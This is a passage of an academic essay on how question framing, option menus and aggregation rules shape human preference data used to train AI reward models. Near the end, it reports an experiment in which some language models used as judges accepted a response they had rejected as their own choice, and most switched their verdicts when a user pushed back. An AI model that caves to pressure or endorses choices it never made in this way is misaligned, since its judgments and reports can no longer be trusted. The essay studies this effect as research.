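A stricter standard would treat two frames as equivalent only if they convey the same relevant information, including anything they hint at. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to apply this standard. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that versions of a problem should elicit the same preference if people recognise them as equivalent when shown together. Grüne-Yanoff asks, "Recognized by whom?", since the experimenter and the person choosing may disagree. The philosopher John Broome puts two outcomes in the same class if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. Using this to judge framing effects is circular, because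 we would already need to know whether it is irrational to respond differently to the two frames.

A sceptic could therefore explain away almost any framing effect by saying that the two frames conveyed different information. Salant and Rubinstein exclude from their model any information relevant to a rational assessment of the options. This exclusion seems to support the objection that asking about truthfulness instead of helpfulness changes the question, not just the frame.

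A designer can use a looser standard that admits any frame a competent person could adopt in good faith, without deceiving annotators or hiding relevant facts from them. Helpfulness and truthfulness are both admissible criteria under this standard, though they are different qualities. Answers that vary with the frame then no longer show that annotators are irrational. They still show that the record depends on which admissible question the designer picked, which is enough to support the argument that neutrality is impossible.

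It is less clear how many questions are affected. Grüne-Yanoff cites a 1998 meta-analysis of 136 research reports by Anton Kühberger, which found a framing effect overall. But the experiments differed so much that Kühberger thought it impossible to speak of "the framing effect". Evidence about annotators is more limited, and most of the paired scores Ghafouri and colleagues compared for equivalent prompts were close together. It is reasonable to conclude from the wider literature that many questions are affected, but nobody has measured what share of real annotation questions are.

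### Is one frame the correct one?

Two imaginary annotators illustrate the third premise. The first sees the two Friday messages with one already selected. She values the short message at 3 and the longer answer at 3.5, but adds a bonus of 1 to whichever is preselected. If the short message is preselected, she compares 4 with 3.5 and keeps it. If the longer answer is preselected, she compares 4.5 with 3 and keeps that. The two frames produce different answers, but she already preferred the longer answer and will report that preference if nothing is preselected. For her, one frame is better than the others at revealing what she already wanted, so the third premise is false.

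The second annotator cares about speed and about tact. If the question mentions a busy morning, she thinks about speed and picks the shorter message. If it mentions a strict manager, she thinks about tact and picks the longer one. She has never weighed speed against tact, so she has no overall ranking that either question could reveal or distort.

Salant and Rubinstein would put both women in the same class, in which each frame triggers its own ordering of the options. A table of their choices would not show that one has an underlying preference and the other doesn't. Deciding that takes further evidence or assumptions, and Salant and Rubinstein warn that equating a person's choices with her well-being is itself a strong assumption.

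The second annotator could often consider speed and tact together, and she might then form a stable view. But Grüne-Yanoff reports an argument by the economist Michael Bacharach that some frames can't be combined. A person can see the same marks as Greek letters or as geometric shapes, but not as both at once. Even if the annotator does combine speed and tact, her view will be new, and it won't show that one of the earlier questions was correct.

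It is hard to prove that someone has no prior preference, because an opponent can always say that the person has one that no test has found. Such a preference would still allow for a correct frame in principle, but a designer can't use it to choose between two questions if it shows up neither in the person's answers nor in the rest of their behaviour.

### Which senses survive

If neutrality means that asking has no influence, the argument shows that it is impossible wherever admissible frames yield different answers. It is also impossible where every frame would lead a person to the same new view, because asking still created that view. If neutrality means getting the same answer under every admissible frame, it is impossible exactly where the second premise holds, that is, where those frames yield different answers. It is possible where a person's view is settled or one option is plainly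 better.

Accurate reporting is more robust. It is impossible when a person has no prior preference to report, but still possible for people like the annotator who responds to preselection. A designer who found that this annotator's answers changed with the frame would be wrong to give up on measuring what she wants.

Symmetry is possible even where people have no prior preferences. The designer can randomise the order, describe both options equally fully and offer the same range of responses for each. This can make a practical difference, as the fuller wording of the disease problem did. But OpenAI's instruction to its annotators to reward epistemic humility applied equally to every answer and could still favour cautious ones, much as the open field favours softball.

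A designer can also avoid choosing a frame for the purpose of favouring an outcome, because this depends on her reasons and not on how people respond. Her reasons are hard for outsiders to verify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that some defenders of state neutrality stopped applying it to officials' aims, which are not always visible and may be mixed, and instead applied it to the justifications officials give in public.

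This leaves the problem of the privileged church. Suppose a company has no view on whether cautious answers are better for users, but tells annotators to prefer them because it wants to avoid lawsuits. The justification does not depend on any type of answer being better in itself, but the instruction still promotes cautious answers as a means to that end. The encyclopedia describes a stricter version of neutrality that also forbids this. A company could meet the stricter version and still bias its data through carelessness, so good faith alone is a low standard.

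### A comparison with political neutrality in AI

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion about what models say rather than how developers question people. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that it is impossible because moderate views are also a political position, because refusing to take a side favours the stronger one, and because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. They also argue on technical grounds that people with their own biases produce the training data and the feedback, and that a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular response.

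Some of these arguments don't show that neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent, but this only makes neutral intentions hard to confirm. The point about tolerance counts against anyone who claims to rely on no values, which Patten does not claim. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral in a particular domain, as when a country stays out of a dispute to keep an ally's friendship. A developer could use symmetrical questions because she values fairness, without claiming that fairness is neutral. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept that it rests on particular values.

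They propose approximating neutrality in practice, following the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it can be a matter of degree. They describe eight techniques, including refusing to answer, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, disclosing a model's biases and encouraging a variety of models with different leanings. Each has drawbacks. Refusal is easy to understand and favours no side, but it gives the user no help. Presenting many viewpoints is more informative, but someone has to decide which are reasonable, and giving them equal space can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

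Fisher and colleagues describe a technique called uniform neutrality, which closely resembles giving the same answer under every frame. The model responds in about the same way whatever it knows about the user, so a question about registering to vote gets equally useful answers in liberal and conservative states. This kind of consistency comes in degrees. A designer can likewise count how many admissible frames lead to the same answer and try to increase the number. Symmetry also comes in degrees, because she can remove one imbalance at a time. But if the annotator has no prior preference, no question can get a more accurate report of it than another. "Approximate neutrality" is therefore useful advice for elicitation only if the designer says which sense of neutrality she is approximating.

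Choosing the target also involves judgment. When Fisher and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they first decided which technique was desirable for each type of question and described these choices as subjective. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its responses on political opinions. Whether that is a success depends on whether one agrees that a model should answer such questions this way.

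### Two inferences that do not follow

Some frames can be better than others even if none is neutral. Thaler concluded that because a choice is unavoidable, one should try to choose well. The third premise is only that prior preferences sometimes fail to determine a correct frame. Frames can still be compared on other grounds, such as whether a question misleads people, leaves out a relevant fact or describes one option more fully than the other. These standards are not value-free, but a designer can defend her values openly instead of claiming to have none.

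Formats also differ in how much they reveal. In Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, people conveyed their preferences to an AI either by writing a prompt or by making choices. As few as two choices had the same predictive value as a written prompt. Participants often picked the less accurate method for themselves, so letting people choose how to answer doesn't guarantee a better record. (If the researchers judged accuracy by further choices, that may have given the choice format an advantage.)

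Answers can be influenced and still carry information. Suppose that half of a group of annotators like cautious answers and half don't, and that an instruction pushes everyone towards caution. Those who like caution choose the cautious answer 90% of the time, and the others choose it 50% of the time. If an annotator chooses the cautious answer, the probability that she likes caution rises from 50% to about 64%. If she rejects it, the probability falls to about 17%. The answers would carry no information about who likes caution only if both groups were equally likely to choose the cautious one.

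To interpret the answers, the developer needs to know about the push, because in this example 70% of choices favour caution although only half of the annotators like it.

Constructed preferences can carry information too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They distinguish such answers from non-attitudes and from answers that vary with features a model should not learn, such as surface wording. Some answers are informative only while the frame stays fixed. The annotator who chose the longer answer after reading about a strict manager has given decent evidence of what she wants when she has a strict manager in mind, but much less evidence of what she wants on a busy morning.

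## Attempts to find an answer that does not depend on the frame

Even if no single frame is neutral, a designer might reach a result that doesn't depend on the frame by combining answers from several frames or correcting for their influence. She could count only the preferences that hold under every frame, or infer what people want from those whose answers don't change with the frame. She could also randomise the frame and average the answers, or work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes.

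A made-up example shows how much each of these attempts can achieve. A hundred annotators compare two versions of a chatbot's answer about removing a wasps' nest. Only version A includes a safety warning. The instructions remind annotators either that some users are beginners or that some are professionals, and both reminders are true. Forty annotators choose A whichever reminder they read, and 30 always choose B. The other 30 follow the frame, choosing A after reading about beginners and B after reading about professionals. A therefore gets 70% if everyone reads about beginners and 40% if everyone reads about professionals. A designer who uses only one reminder thus determines which version wins.

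### Keeping only what holds under every frame

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to respect people's choices where they agree and to live with the ambiguity where they conflict. Let C(X, d) be the options a person is willing to choose from a set X under an "ancillary condition" d, which is roughly what Salant and Rubinstein call a frame. Then

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every admissible situation (X, d) that offers both x and y.

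P* ranks x above y for someone who never chooses y when she could have x. It ranks A above B for 40 of the annotators and B above A for another 30. The relation is incomplete because it gives no ranking for the 30 who follow the reminder, each of whom sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A.

The gap is not indifference. Suppose A+ is A with a typo corrected. A frame-follower always chooses A+ over A, but she may still choose B over A+ after reading about professionals. If she were indifferent between A and B, the small improvement should have led her to choose A+ over B.

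Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* draws the most distinctions of any criterion that never condemns a choice made in an admissible situation, so ranking the options it leaves unranked would mean overruling some of those choices. They also prove that P* never ranks options in a circle, provided there is data on choices from every finite set of options, including sets of three or more. In one of their examples, a person picks a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. Because her choices between a and c conflict, P* leaves those two unranked, and a comes out best overall. Without the three-way choice, P* would rank the options in a circle. Annotators often see only two answers at a time, so a developer who applied P* to their comparisons could get a circular ranking.

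The word "never" also makes the test very strict in practice, since one careless click leaves a pair unranked. Taken literally, P* would leave unranked about a third of the pairs that participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged twice, although the frame was the same both times.

The biggest judgment call is which situations are admissible. To separate options from ancillary conditions, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour is part of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car, whereas the time at which the person chooses is an ancillary condition because it is part of the act of choosing. They accept that other analysts may separate the two differently.

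They also allow an analyst to discard situations in which people misread their options. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when he has to read part of the description in a dark room. The choice of x is the better guide to what he prefers. Discarding situations can only add to the pairs that P* ranks. In the wasps' nest example, a designer who discards the reminder about professionals as misleading gets 70 annotators for A and 30 for B, while one who discards the reminder about beginners gets 40 for A and 60 for B.

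Annotators can't settle this by voting on which reminder to use. As Bernheim and Rangel point out, a choice between choice situations is also a choice situation, and its result may conflict with the others. A designer who keeps both reminders has 40 of the 100 annotators for A, 30 for B and 30 with no ranking. The designer must still decide whether A's lead is enough without a majority.

### Learning from people the frame does not move

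To apply P*, a designer has to observe each annotator under both reminders, and seeing one may affect how an annotator responds to the other. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, need only one answer from each person, but they make four assumptions.

1. What a person prefers does not depend on the frame.
2. Which frame she sees is unrelated to how she would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
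3. If she would choose the same option under both frames, she prefers that option.
4. The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction.

Now give half the annotators each reminder. Among those who read about professionals, only people who always choose A will choose it, so A's 40% measures how common they are. Among those who read about beginners, only people who always choose B will choose it, and B's 30% measures how common those are. So 70% of annotators choose consistently, and the share of them who prefer A is

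0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) ≈ 57%.

The designer learns this without finding out which individuals are consistent.

The fourth assumption looks doubtful for instructions, because some people resist a hint. Suppose that 30 annotators always choose A, 20 always choose B, 40 follow the reminder and 10 do the opposite of what it suggests. A still gets 70% after the reminder about beginners (30 + 40) and 40% after the one about professionals (30 + 10), so the formula still gives 57%. But A's share among the 50 consistent annotators is now 60%. The formula counts the contrarians as consistent choosers, equally divided between the options, which pulls the estimate towards one half. Goldin and Reck show that an estimate above one half is still valid as a minimum. A designer can also look for violations of the assumption by checking whether any subgroup moves in the opposite direction to the reminder.

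The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under both frames. Annotators who are impressed by longer answers might choose A under both frames because the warning makes it a few lines longer. The method would record this as a genuine preference for the warning.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the 57% applies to only 70 of the 100 annotators. The share of the whole group that prefers A could be anywhere from 40% (if none of the frame-followers do) to 70% (if they all do). Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 10% and 100%.

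Goldin and Reck applied the method to a pension plan at a large American firm, which in 1998 switched from letting new employees opt in to enrolling them unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% before the change and 85.9% after it. By the formula, 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. To estimate precisely what the rest preferred, the researchers had to assume how they differed from the consistent employees. If the two groups have the same preferences on average once pay, age, sex and race are matched, about 75% of the workforce wanted the pension. If the employees who ignore the default are those who care most about the choice, about 69% wanted it.

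The two groups did differ. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among employees who chose consistently, the higher earners were also much more likely to want the pension. Annotators may differ in a similar way. Those who know a lot about wasps might ignore the reminder and also see less need for a warning.

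Researchers can learn about frame-followers by varying how easily the frame moves people, for example by changing the time pressure. Suppose that with twice as long to decide, A's share is 55% after one reminder and 45% after the other. Now 45 annotators always choose A, 45 always choose B and only 10 follow the frame. Of the 20 who have stopped following it, five choose A and 15 choose B, so A's share among consistent choosers drops from 57% to 50%. This inference assumes that extra time changes how easily the reminder sways people but not what they want. That is plausible for someone who was rushing, but much less so for someone who used the time to form a view.

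### Randomising the frame

A simpler approach is to show different frames to different annotators at random and pool the answers. If a share w of them read about beginners, A's share in percent is

40 + 30w.

An even mix gives A 55%. A has a majority only if w is greater than one third, so whether A wins depends on the mixture, and someone has to justify the mixture they choose.

The order of the answers on the screen is a case where an even mix of frames can be justified. Suppose the 30 frame-followers ignore the reminders and choose whichever version is on the left. There are only two arrangements, and swapping the labels A and B turns one into the other, so a procedure that treats the versions alike must use each arrangement half the time. A then gets 40 + 15 = 55 votes and B gets 30 + 15 = 45. Because an even mix splits the frame-followers equally, it always picks the same winner as the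 consistent choosers. The designer doesn't need to know who is sensitive to position, or how strongly.

The margin is less reliable. Goldin and Reck note that randomising a question's wording evenly pulls a referendum result towards 50%, which can change the outcome if the measure needs more than a simple majority. Suppose that 50 voters always favour a measure, 20 always oppose it and 30 follow the wording. The measure gets 65% of all votes but 71% among consistent voters, so under a two-thirds rule it would fail on the first count and pass on the second. A reward model has a similar problem. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% share for A implies a score gap of about 0.20, while 57% implies about 0.29, so even with perfect randomisation of position, the model would understate how much the consistent annotators prefer the warning.

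Randomising also lets the designer measure the effect of position, as long as she records who saw which arrangement. If 70% of annotators choose option A when it is on the left and 40% choose it when it is on the right, position is changing the choices of at least 30 annotators in every hundred. Ghafouri and colleagues propose randomising order as one check on annotation data, to detect people who settle for the first acceptable answer.

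Wording cannot be reversed in this way. Swapping the labels A and B does not change the sentence "some users are beginners", and that sentence has no single opposite. A designer could pair it with the reminder about professionals, but she could equally remind annotators that some users are in a hurry, have children nearby or have already read the label on the spray. Suppose she adds the reminders about hurry and about the label, both of which lead the frame-followers to choose B, and uses all four reminders equally often. Now w is one quarter, A gets 47.5% and B wins, although all four reminders are true and have equal weight. If she had instead split the reminder about beginners into two near-duplicates, A would have gained votes for no better reason.

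She could base the weights on who asks the chatbot about wasps' nests instead of on her list. If a fifth of those people are beginners, she might set w at one fifth, which gives A 46%. This is easier to defend than counting sentences. But this choice assumes that the instructions should reflect the typical user, and someone who cares most about preventing injuries could reasonably give beginners more weight.

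### Reconstructing an error-free choice

One proposal is to estimate what people would choose if they reasoned without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how behavioural economists do this. The economists decide what counts as an error, such as a lapse of attention or self-control, and treat choices that depend on such errors as mistakes. Then they reconstruct the underlying preference they assume the person has.

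In one fairly precise version of the method, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about health risks contradict one another. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting a model to those answers that includes terms for two common distortions, misjudging probabilities and having an extra dislike of losses. The doctor then resets both terms to the values a perfectly rational person would have and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

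Purification is well justified when there is a standard outside the person's own judgments. If several companies sell identical energy at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff because the price list confused her has made a mistake. For most framing effects, there is no such standard. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, but only $3.12 when choosing between a mug and money. Being told that one already owns the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but an economist cannot tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

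Infante and colleagues argue that the approach implicitly models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Correcting the shell's distortions should then reveal the agent's consistent preferences. To test this idea, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which matters more. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever is at the front, he can take it without any error in reasoning, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

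If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking when his reasons did not favor either option. Joe has not invented that ranking, so an economist who attributed it to him would not be discovering a preference he already had.

In *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016) defends purification against the charges that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence for claims about them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that his defence still relies on an inner rational agent. Hausman is surely right that there can be evidence. If a frame-follower chooses B after reading about professionals, but has complained to the company every time its chatbot left out a warning, there is good reason to think that she prefers A. That inference requires only other facts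 about her, not an inner agent. The critique is much stronger when there are no such facts about a person.

The result for the 30 frame-followers as a group depends on which reminder the designer thinks misled them. If she decides that the reminder about professionals distracted them from the danger, the purified share for A is 70%. If she decides that the reminder about beginners alarmed them needlessly, it is 40%. She could instead give everyone both reminders. That might produce steadier answers, as it did in Druckman's experiments, but it would be a third frame.

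### What the designer still has to decide

These methods do limit what a designer can do unnoticed. If she uses one reminder and publishes only the result, an outsider sees 70% or 40% and can't tell that the other figure was possible. P* requires her to list the situations she considers admissible. Goldin and Reck's formula requires her to collect answers under two frames and accept assumptions that others can challenge. Randomising requires weights, and purification requires an account of what went wrong in people's reasoning. Critics can redo the calculations with a different list or different weights. The designer therefore has less discretion, and her use of it is more visible, but in the wasps' nest example her remaining choices can still decide whether A gets a majority.

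If the frame-followers have no preference beyond their answers to the two reminders, P* describes them correctly, because they have no ranking for it to leave out. Goldin and Reck observe that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers lack preferences that should count can stop at their formula. On that view, the range from 40% to 70% no longer contains an unknown true figure, although the designer still has to decide whether the 70 consistent choosers may decide for all 100 people. Randomising adds no information about what the frame-followers want, but an even mix divides their votes equally, which may be a fair way to stop the frame from favouring one version when the developer needs a single result. Purification does worst, because it would attribute the designer's own preference to them.

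However, these answers are worth keeping if the chatbot can tell which kind of user it is talking to. The 30 annotators choose the warning with beginners in mind and reject it with professionals in mind, so the chatbot can include it for beginners and omit it for professionals. The developer has to treat the annotators as inconsistent only when insisting on one version for everybody.

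## How framing carries through to the collective outcome

A company that insists on one version for everybody has to combine its annotators' answers, which removes some kinds of error. Mistakes such as misreading a message or clicking the wrong button will probably point in different directions and roughly cancel in a large enough group. Framing effects do not cancel this way, so a developer still has to worry about the wording, however many annotators it hires.

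### Adding the frame to the formula

In the Bradley-Terry formula, call the gap between the two answers' scores Δ, so that Δ = r_A − r_B, and let β be the push that a frame gives towards A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ + β).

Suppose Δ is −0.2 for the two Friday messages. With no framing effect, annotators choose A, the short message, 45% of the time. The company then adds a sentence about how busy users are to its instructions, which shifts the comparison by 0.5 in favor of the short message. A's share rises to σ(0.3), or 57%, and A wins.

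Adding annotators makes the company more certain of the 57% figure, but it doesn't remove the effect of the extra sentence. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way with 100 annotators and about one point with 10,000.

Independent errors average out because β differs from person to person. Suppose the instructions don't mention busy users, but half the annotators happen to imagine a busy manager, which is worth +0.5 to the short message, and half imagine a fussy one, which is worth −0.5. The two halves choose A 57.4% and 33.2% of the time, for an average of 45.3%. A designer can get the same result by counterbalancing, which means giving each half of the annotators a different sentence, but she has to find two sentences with equal and opposite effects. If everyone sees the same interface and instructions, everyone gets the same β, and averaging doesn't cancel it.

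When annotators form a view as they answer, β = 0 marks only the designer's baseline, and 45% is no more accurate a measure of what they wanted than 57%. For these annotators, Δ is not a true preference that β distorts, although the formula makes it look that way.

A frame changes the winner only if its effect is larger than the other option's lead, so framing is most likely to change the winner in close comparisons. With Δ = −0.8, the sentence about busy users would raise A's share from 31% to 43%, and B would still win.

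Training can then magnify the shift. Developers usually reward a language model for high scores but penalise it for moving away from its starting point. If A and B are the only possible answers and are equally likely at first, the ideal result of this training is a model whose odds of giving A rather than B are e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, a score gap of −0.2 produces a model that gives A 12% of the time, and a gap of +0.3 produces one that gives A 95% of the time. The extra sentence raised the share of annotators choosing A by 12 percentage points, but it raised the model's rate of giving A by 83. Real training is messier, and chatbots have more than two possible answers, but a small majority among annotators can become near-uniform behaviour in the model.

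The usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Developers test a reward model on comparisons held back from the training data, and the annotators who made those comparisons also read the sentence about busy users. A reward model that ranks A first agrees with 57% of them, but it would agree with only 45% of annotators who had not read the sentence.

### One dataset, two instructions

Some direct evidence indicates that the instructions given to annotators affect the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. They studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators picked the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half.

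The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves combined. They tested all three on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

| What annotators judged | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
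| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Half one, half the other | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The two halves of the dataset also contain different conversations, so the instruction may not account for the whole gap between 52.4% and 3.7%. A critic could also say, as with any explicit criterion, that these are two different questions rather than two framings of the same one. Either way, the company's choice of criterion greatly affected the scores.

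Siththaranjan and colleagues also built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that annotators' judgments were affected by something the model has no information about. In one version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness judgments, 77% for harmlessness, and only 53% for the mixture. The method had detected that the data combined two instructions, even though nobody had labelled them. It could do this only because the instructions varied. A single instruction given to every annotator would have shifted their answers without widening the range.

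### Options that change the winner

The candidate answers can decide the outcome even if the wording influences nobody. This is a menu effect, and it requires no change in anyone's ranking or in whose answers count. (Ghafouri and colleagues got their 18.6% result by changing whose answers count.)

Suppose five annotators judge the Friday messages, and three prefer A while two prefer B. The company then adds C, a sloppier copy of B. Three annotators rank the messages A, B, C. The other two like having several drafts, even sloppy ones, so they rank them B, C, A. A still beats B by three votes to two. But under the Borda count (two points for a first place, one for a second), A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. Adding C, which had no chance of winning, changes the winner from A to B.

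C helps B because all five annotators prefer B to C, while only three prefer A to C. A sloppier copy of A would have helped A instead. If three annotators ranked A first, its copy second and B last, and the other two ranked B first, A second and the copy last, A would beat B 8 points to 4.

Few developers set out to use a Borda count, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning produces the same ranking as one when annotators differ. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that annotators prefer it to the alternatives. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's predicted win rate match its recorded win rate. Since an answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by score amounts to ranking them by how often they win. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward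 model that can assign any score to any answer. (It also includes a penalty on large scores, so that there is always a best fit.)

For the five annotators, the best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. A reward model with these scores predicts that 58% of annotators will prefer B to A, but 60% of them actually prefer A. Each answer has a single score for all three comparisons, and fitting the unanimous preference for B over C raises B's score above A's.

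The mix of pairs also affects the ranking. If the company shows A with B more than twice as often as it shows either with C, the fitted scores put A first again. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, developers often show some types of response more than others, such as longer or more controversial ones, and this changes the voting rule they are implicitly using. The chapter describes the link to the Borda count as a useful intuition that may not hold exactly in deployed systems.

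If a pool of candidate answers contains many mediocre ones in one style, a good answer in that style has more alternatives it can easily beat. Choosing where the candidate answers come from is therefore part of deciding what the model should be like.

The Borda count is defensible in the example because B may be the better compromise. Two of the five annotators rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) reports a failure that is much harder to defend. When a reward model's score must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, Bradley-Terry fitting can rank A below B even if every annotator prefers A.

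Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns to leave the grant out, although the poorer students lose far more from this than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone. A company that asked people how much each answer was worth to them could in principle do better, so the response format affects which conflicts the company can detect.

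*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, concludes that common training methods are "not value-neutral" because each contains an implicit rule for collective decisions.

### Swapped choices and swapped labels

Research on choice blindness gives some reason to doubt that annotators would notice when a frame has led them to an answer they don't really want. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, handed them the picture they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the other picture. A later study, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, reports that participants in the 2005 experiment missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and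 that some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF. Four times per person, or 200 times in all, the next page showed the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked why it was better. Participants did not point out the swap in 182 of the 200 cases (91%). One participant chose an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, but after the swap praised the rival answer as specific and accurate, even though it mistakenly calls Lucifer a planet.

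The 91% overstates how thoroughly the participants were fooled. In 69 of the 200 cases, their explanation matched their original response rather than the swapped one, and in another 71 it was too vague to match either. Only 42 explanations (21%) drew on the swapped response. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which measured people's pupils, argues that many participants in such experiments notice the swap without reporting it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed about 41% of the changes, but when later asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered one in only 3% of trials.

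Choice blindness is evidence that people monitor their own choices poorly, but it doesn't show that a frame caused the original choice, which may have been sensible. The 91% figure also doesn't estimate how many training labels are wrong, because annotation platforms record the first click and Wu intervened after it. The experiment does cast doubt on written reasons as a safeguard, since people can evidently write a plausible justification for a judgment they never made.

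Some developers might prefer to replace annotators with language models, so Wu also tested fifteen models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and the experimenter then referred to the other response as its choice. Nine models almost always corrected the error. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. When the models gave no reasons for their choice, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%.

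In a separate condition, the experimenter described the choice correctly but called the other response much better and told the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median model then switched in 91.4% of trials. A coding error spoiled the test for two others. A model could reasonably treat someone's firm opinion as evidence about which response is better, so switching is not always a fault. But a company that uses language models as judges still has to decide how to frame the question, and the framing affected these models' answers. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

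Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the annotators' choices. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. The smaller model's test accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss a good deal of the damage.

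To see whether that damage mattered, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. With half the labels reversed, the undamaged reward model scored the picks no higher than random ones, although the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. This failure is expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about preferences.

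Random label reversals affect a majority differently from framing. Suppose that 45% of annotators prefer A, and a fault randomly reverses one label in five. A's recorded share becomes 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 47%, and B still wins. As long as the fault reverses fewer than half of the labels, it can move the result towards a tie but never past it. The sentence about busy users changed only about 12 labels in every hundred, but it changed them all in A's favour, which made A the winner. A reward model that copes well with random errors may therefore offer no protection against framing.

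One of Wu's tests is somewhat closer to framing. Reversing the 30% of labels where the scores were closest did far more harm than reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart, and close pairs are probably also where frames have the most influence. But the test reversed whatever the annotators had chosen, whereas a frame consistently favours one kind of answer.

### The Moral Machine

A dispute about self-driving cars involved both a missing option and contested wording. The Moral Machine was a website that showed people unavoidable accidents and asked which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) presented the results as a study of people's preferences.

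Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) write in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that they realised the data could be used to automate decisions as well as to understand people. From about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million users, they estimated each user's preferences and merged the estimates into one model. A car facing a dilemma would use that model to predict how everyone would vote, then apply a voting rule. The researchers intended this only for cases that neither engineering nor the law settled.

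They also proved that, under their type of model, all the common voting rules can pick the same option, the one with the highest score. The choice of voting rule therefore matters little, and the outcome depends mainly on the comparisons and the model fitted to them. People making those comparisons had no way to say that a car should ignore a person's sex or age.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can choose equal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two versions of a survey. When the only choices were to save men or to save women, 87.7% chose women, but when people could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did.

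These figures are consistent. If the two groups were alike, at least 85.6% of people would put equal treatment first and still save women if they had to choose (87.7 + 97.9 − 100). Their ranking is the same in both versions, and their answers differ only because the options do, which is a menu effect. A model trained on the forced choices would learn that people want cars to favour women, because those data don't show that almost all of them would rather the car ignored gender.

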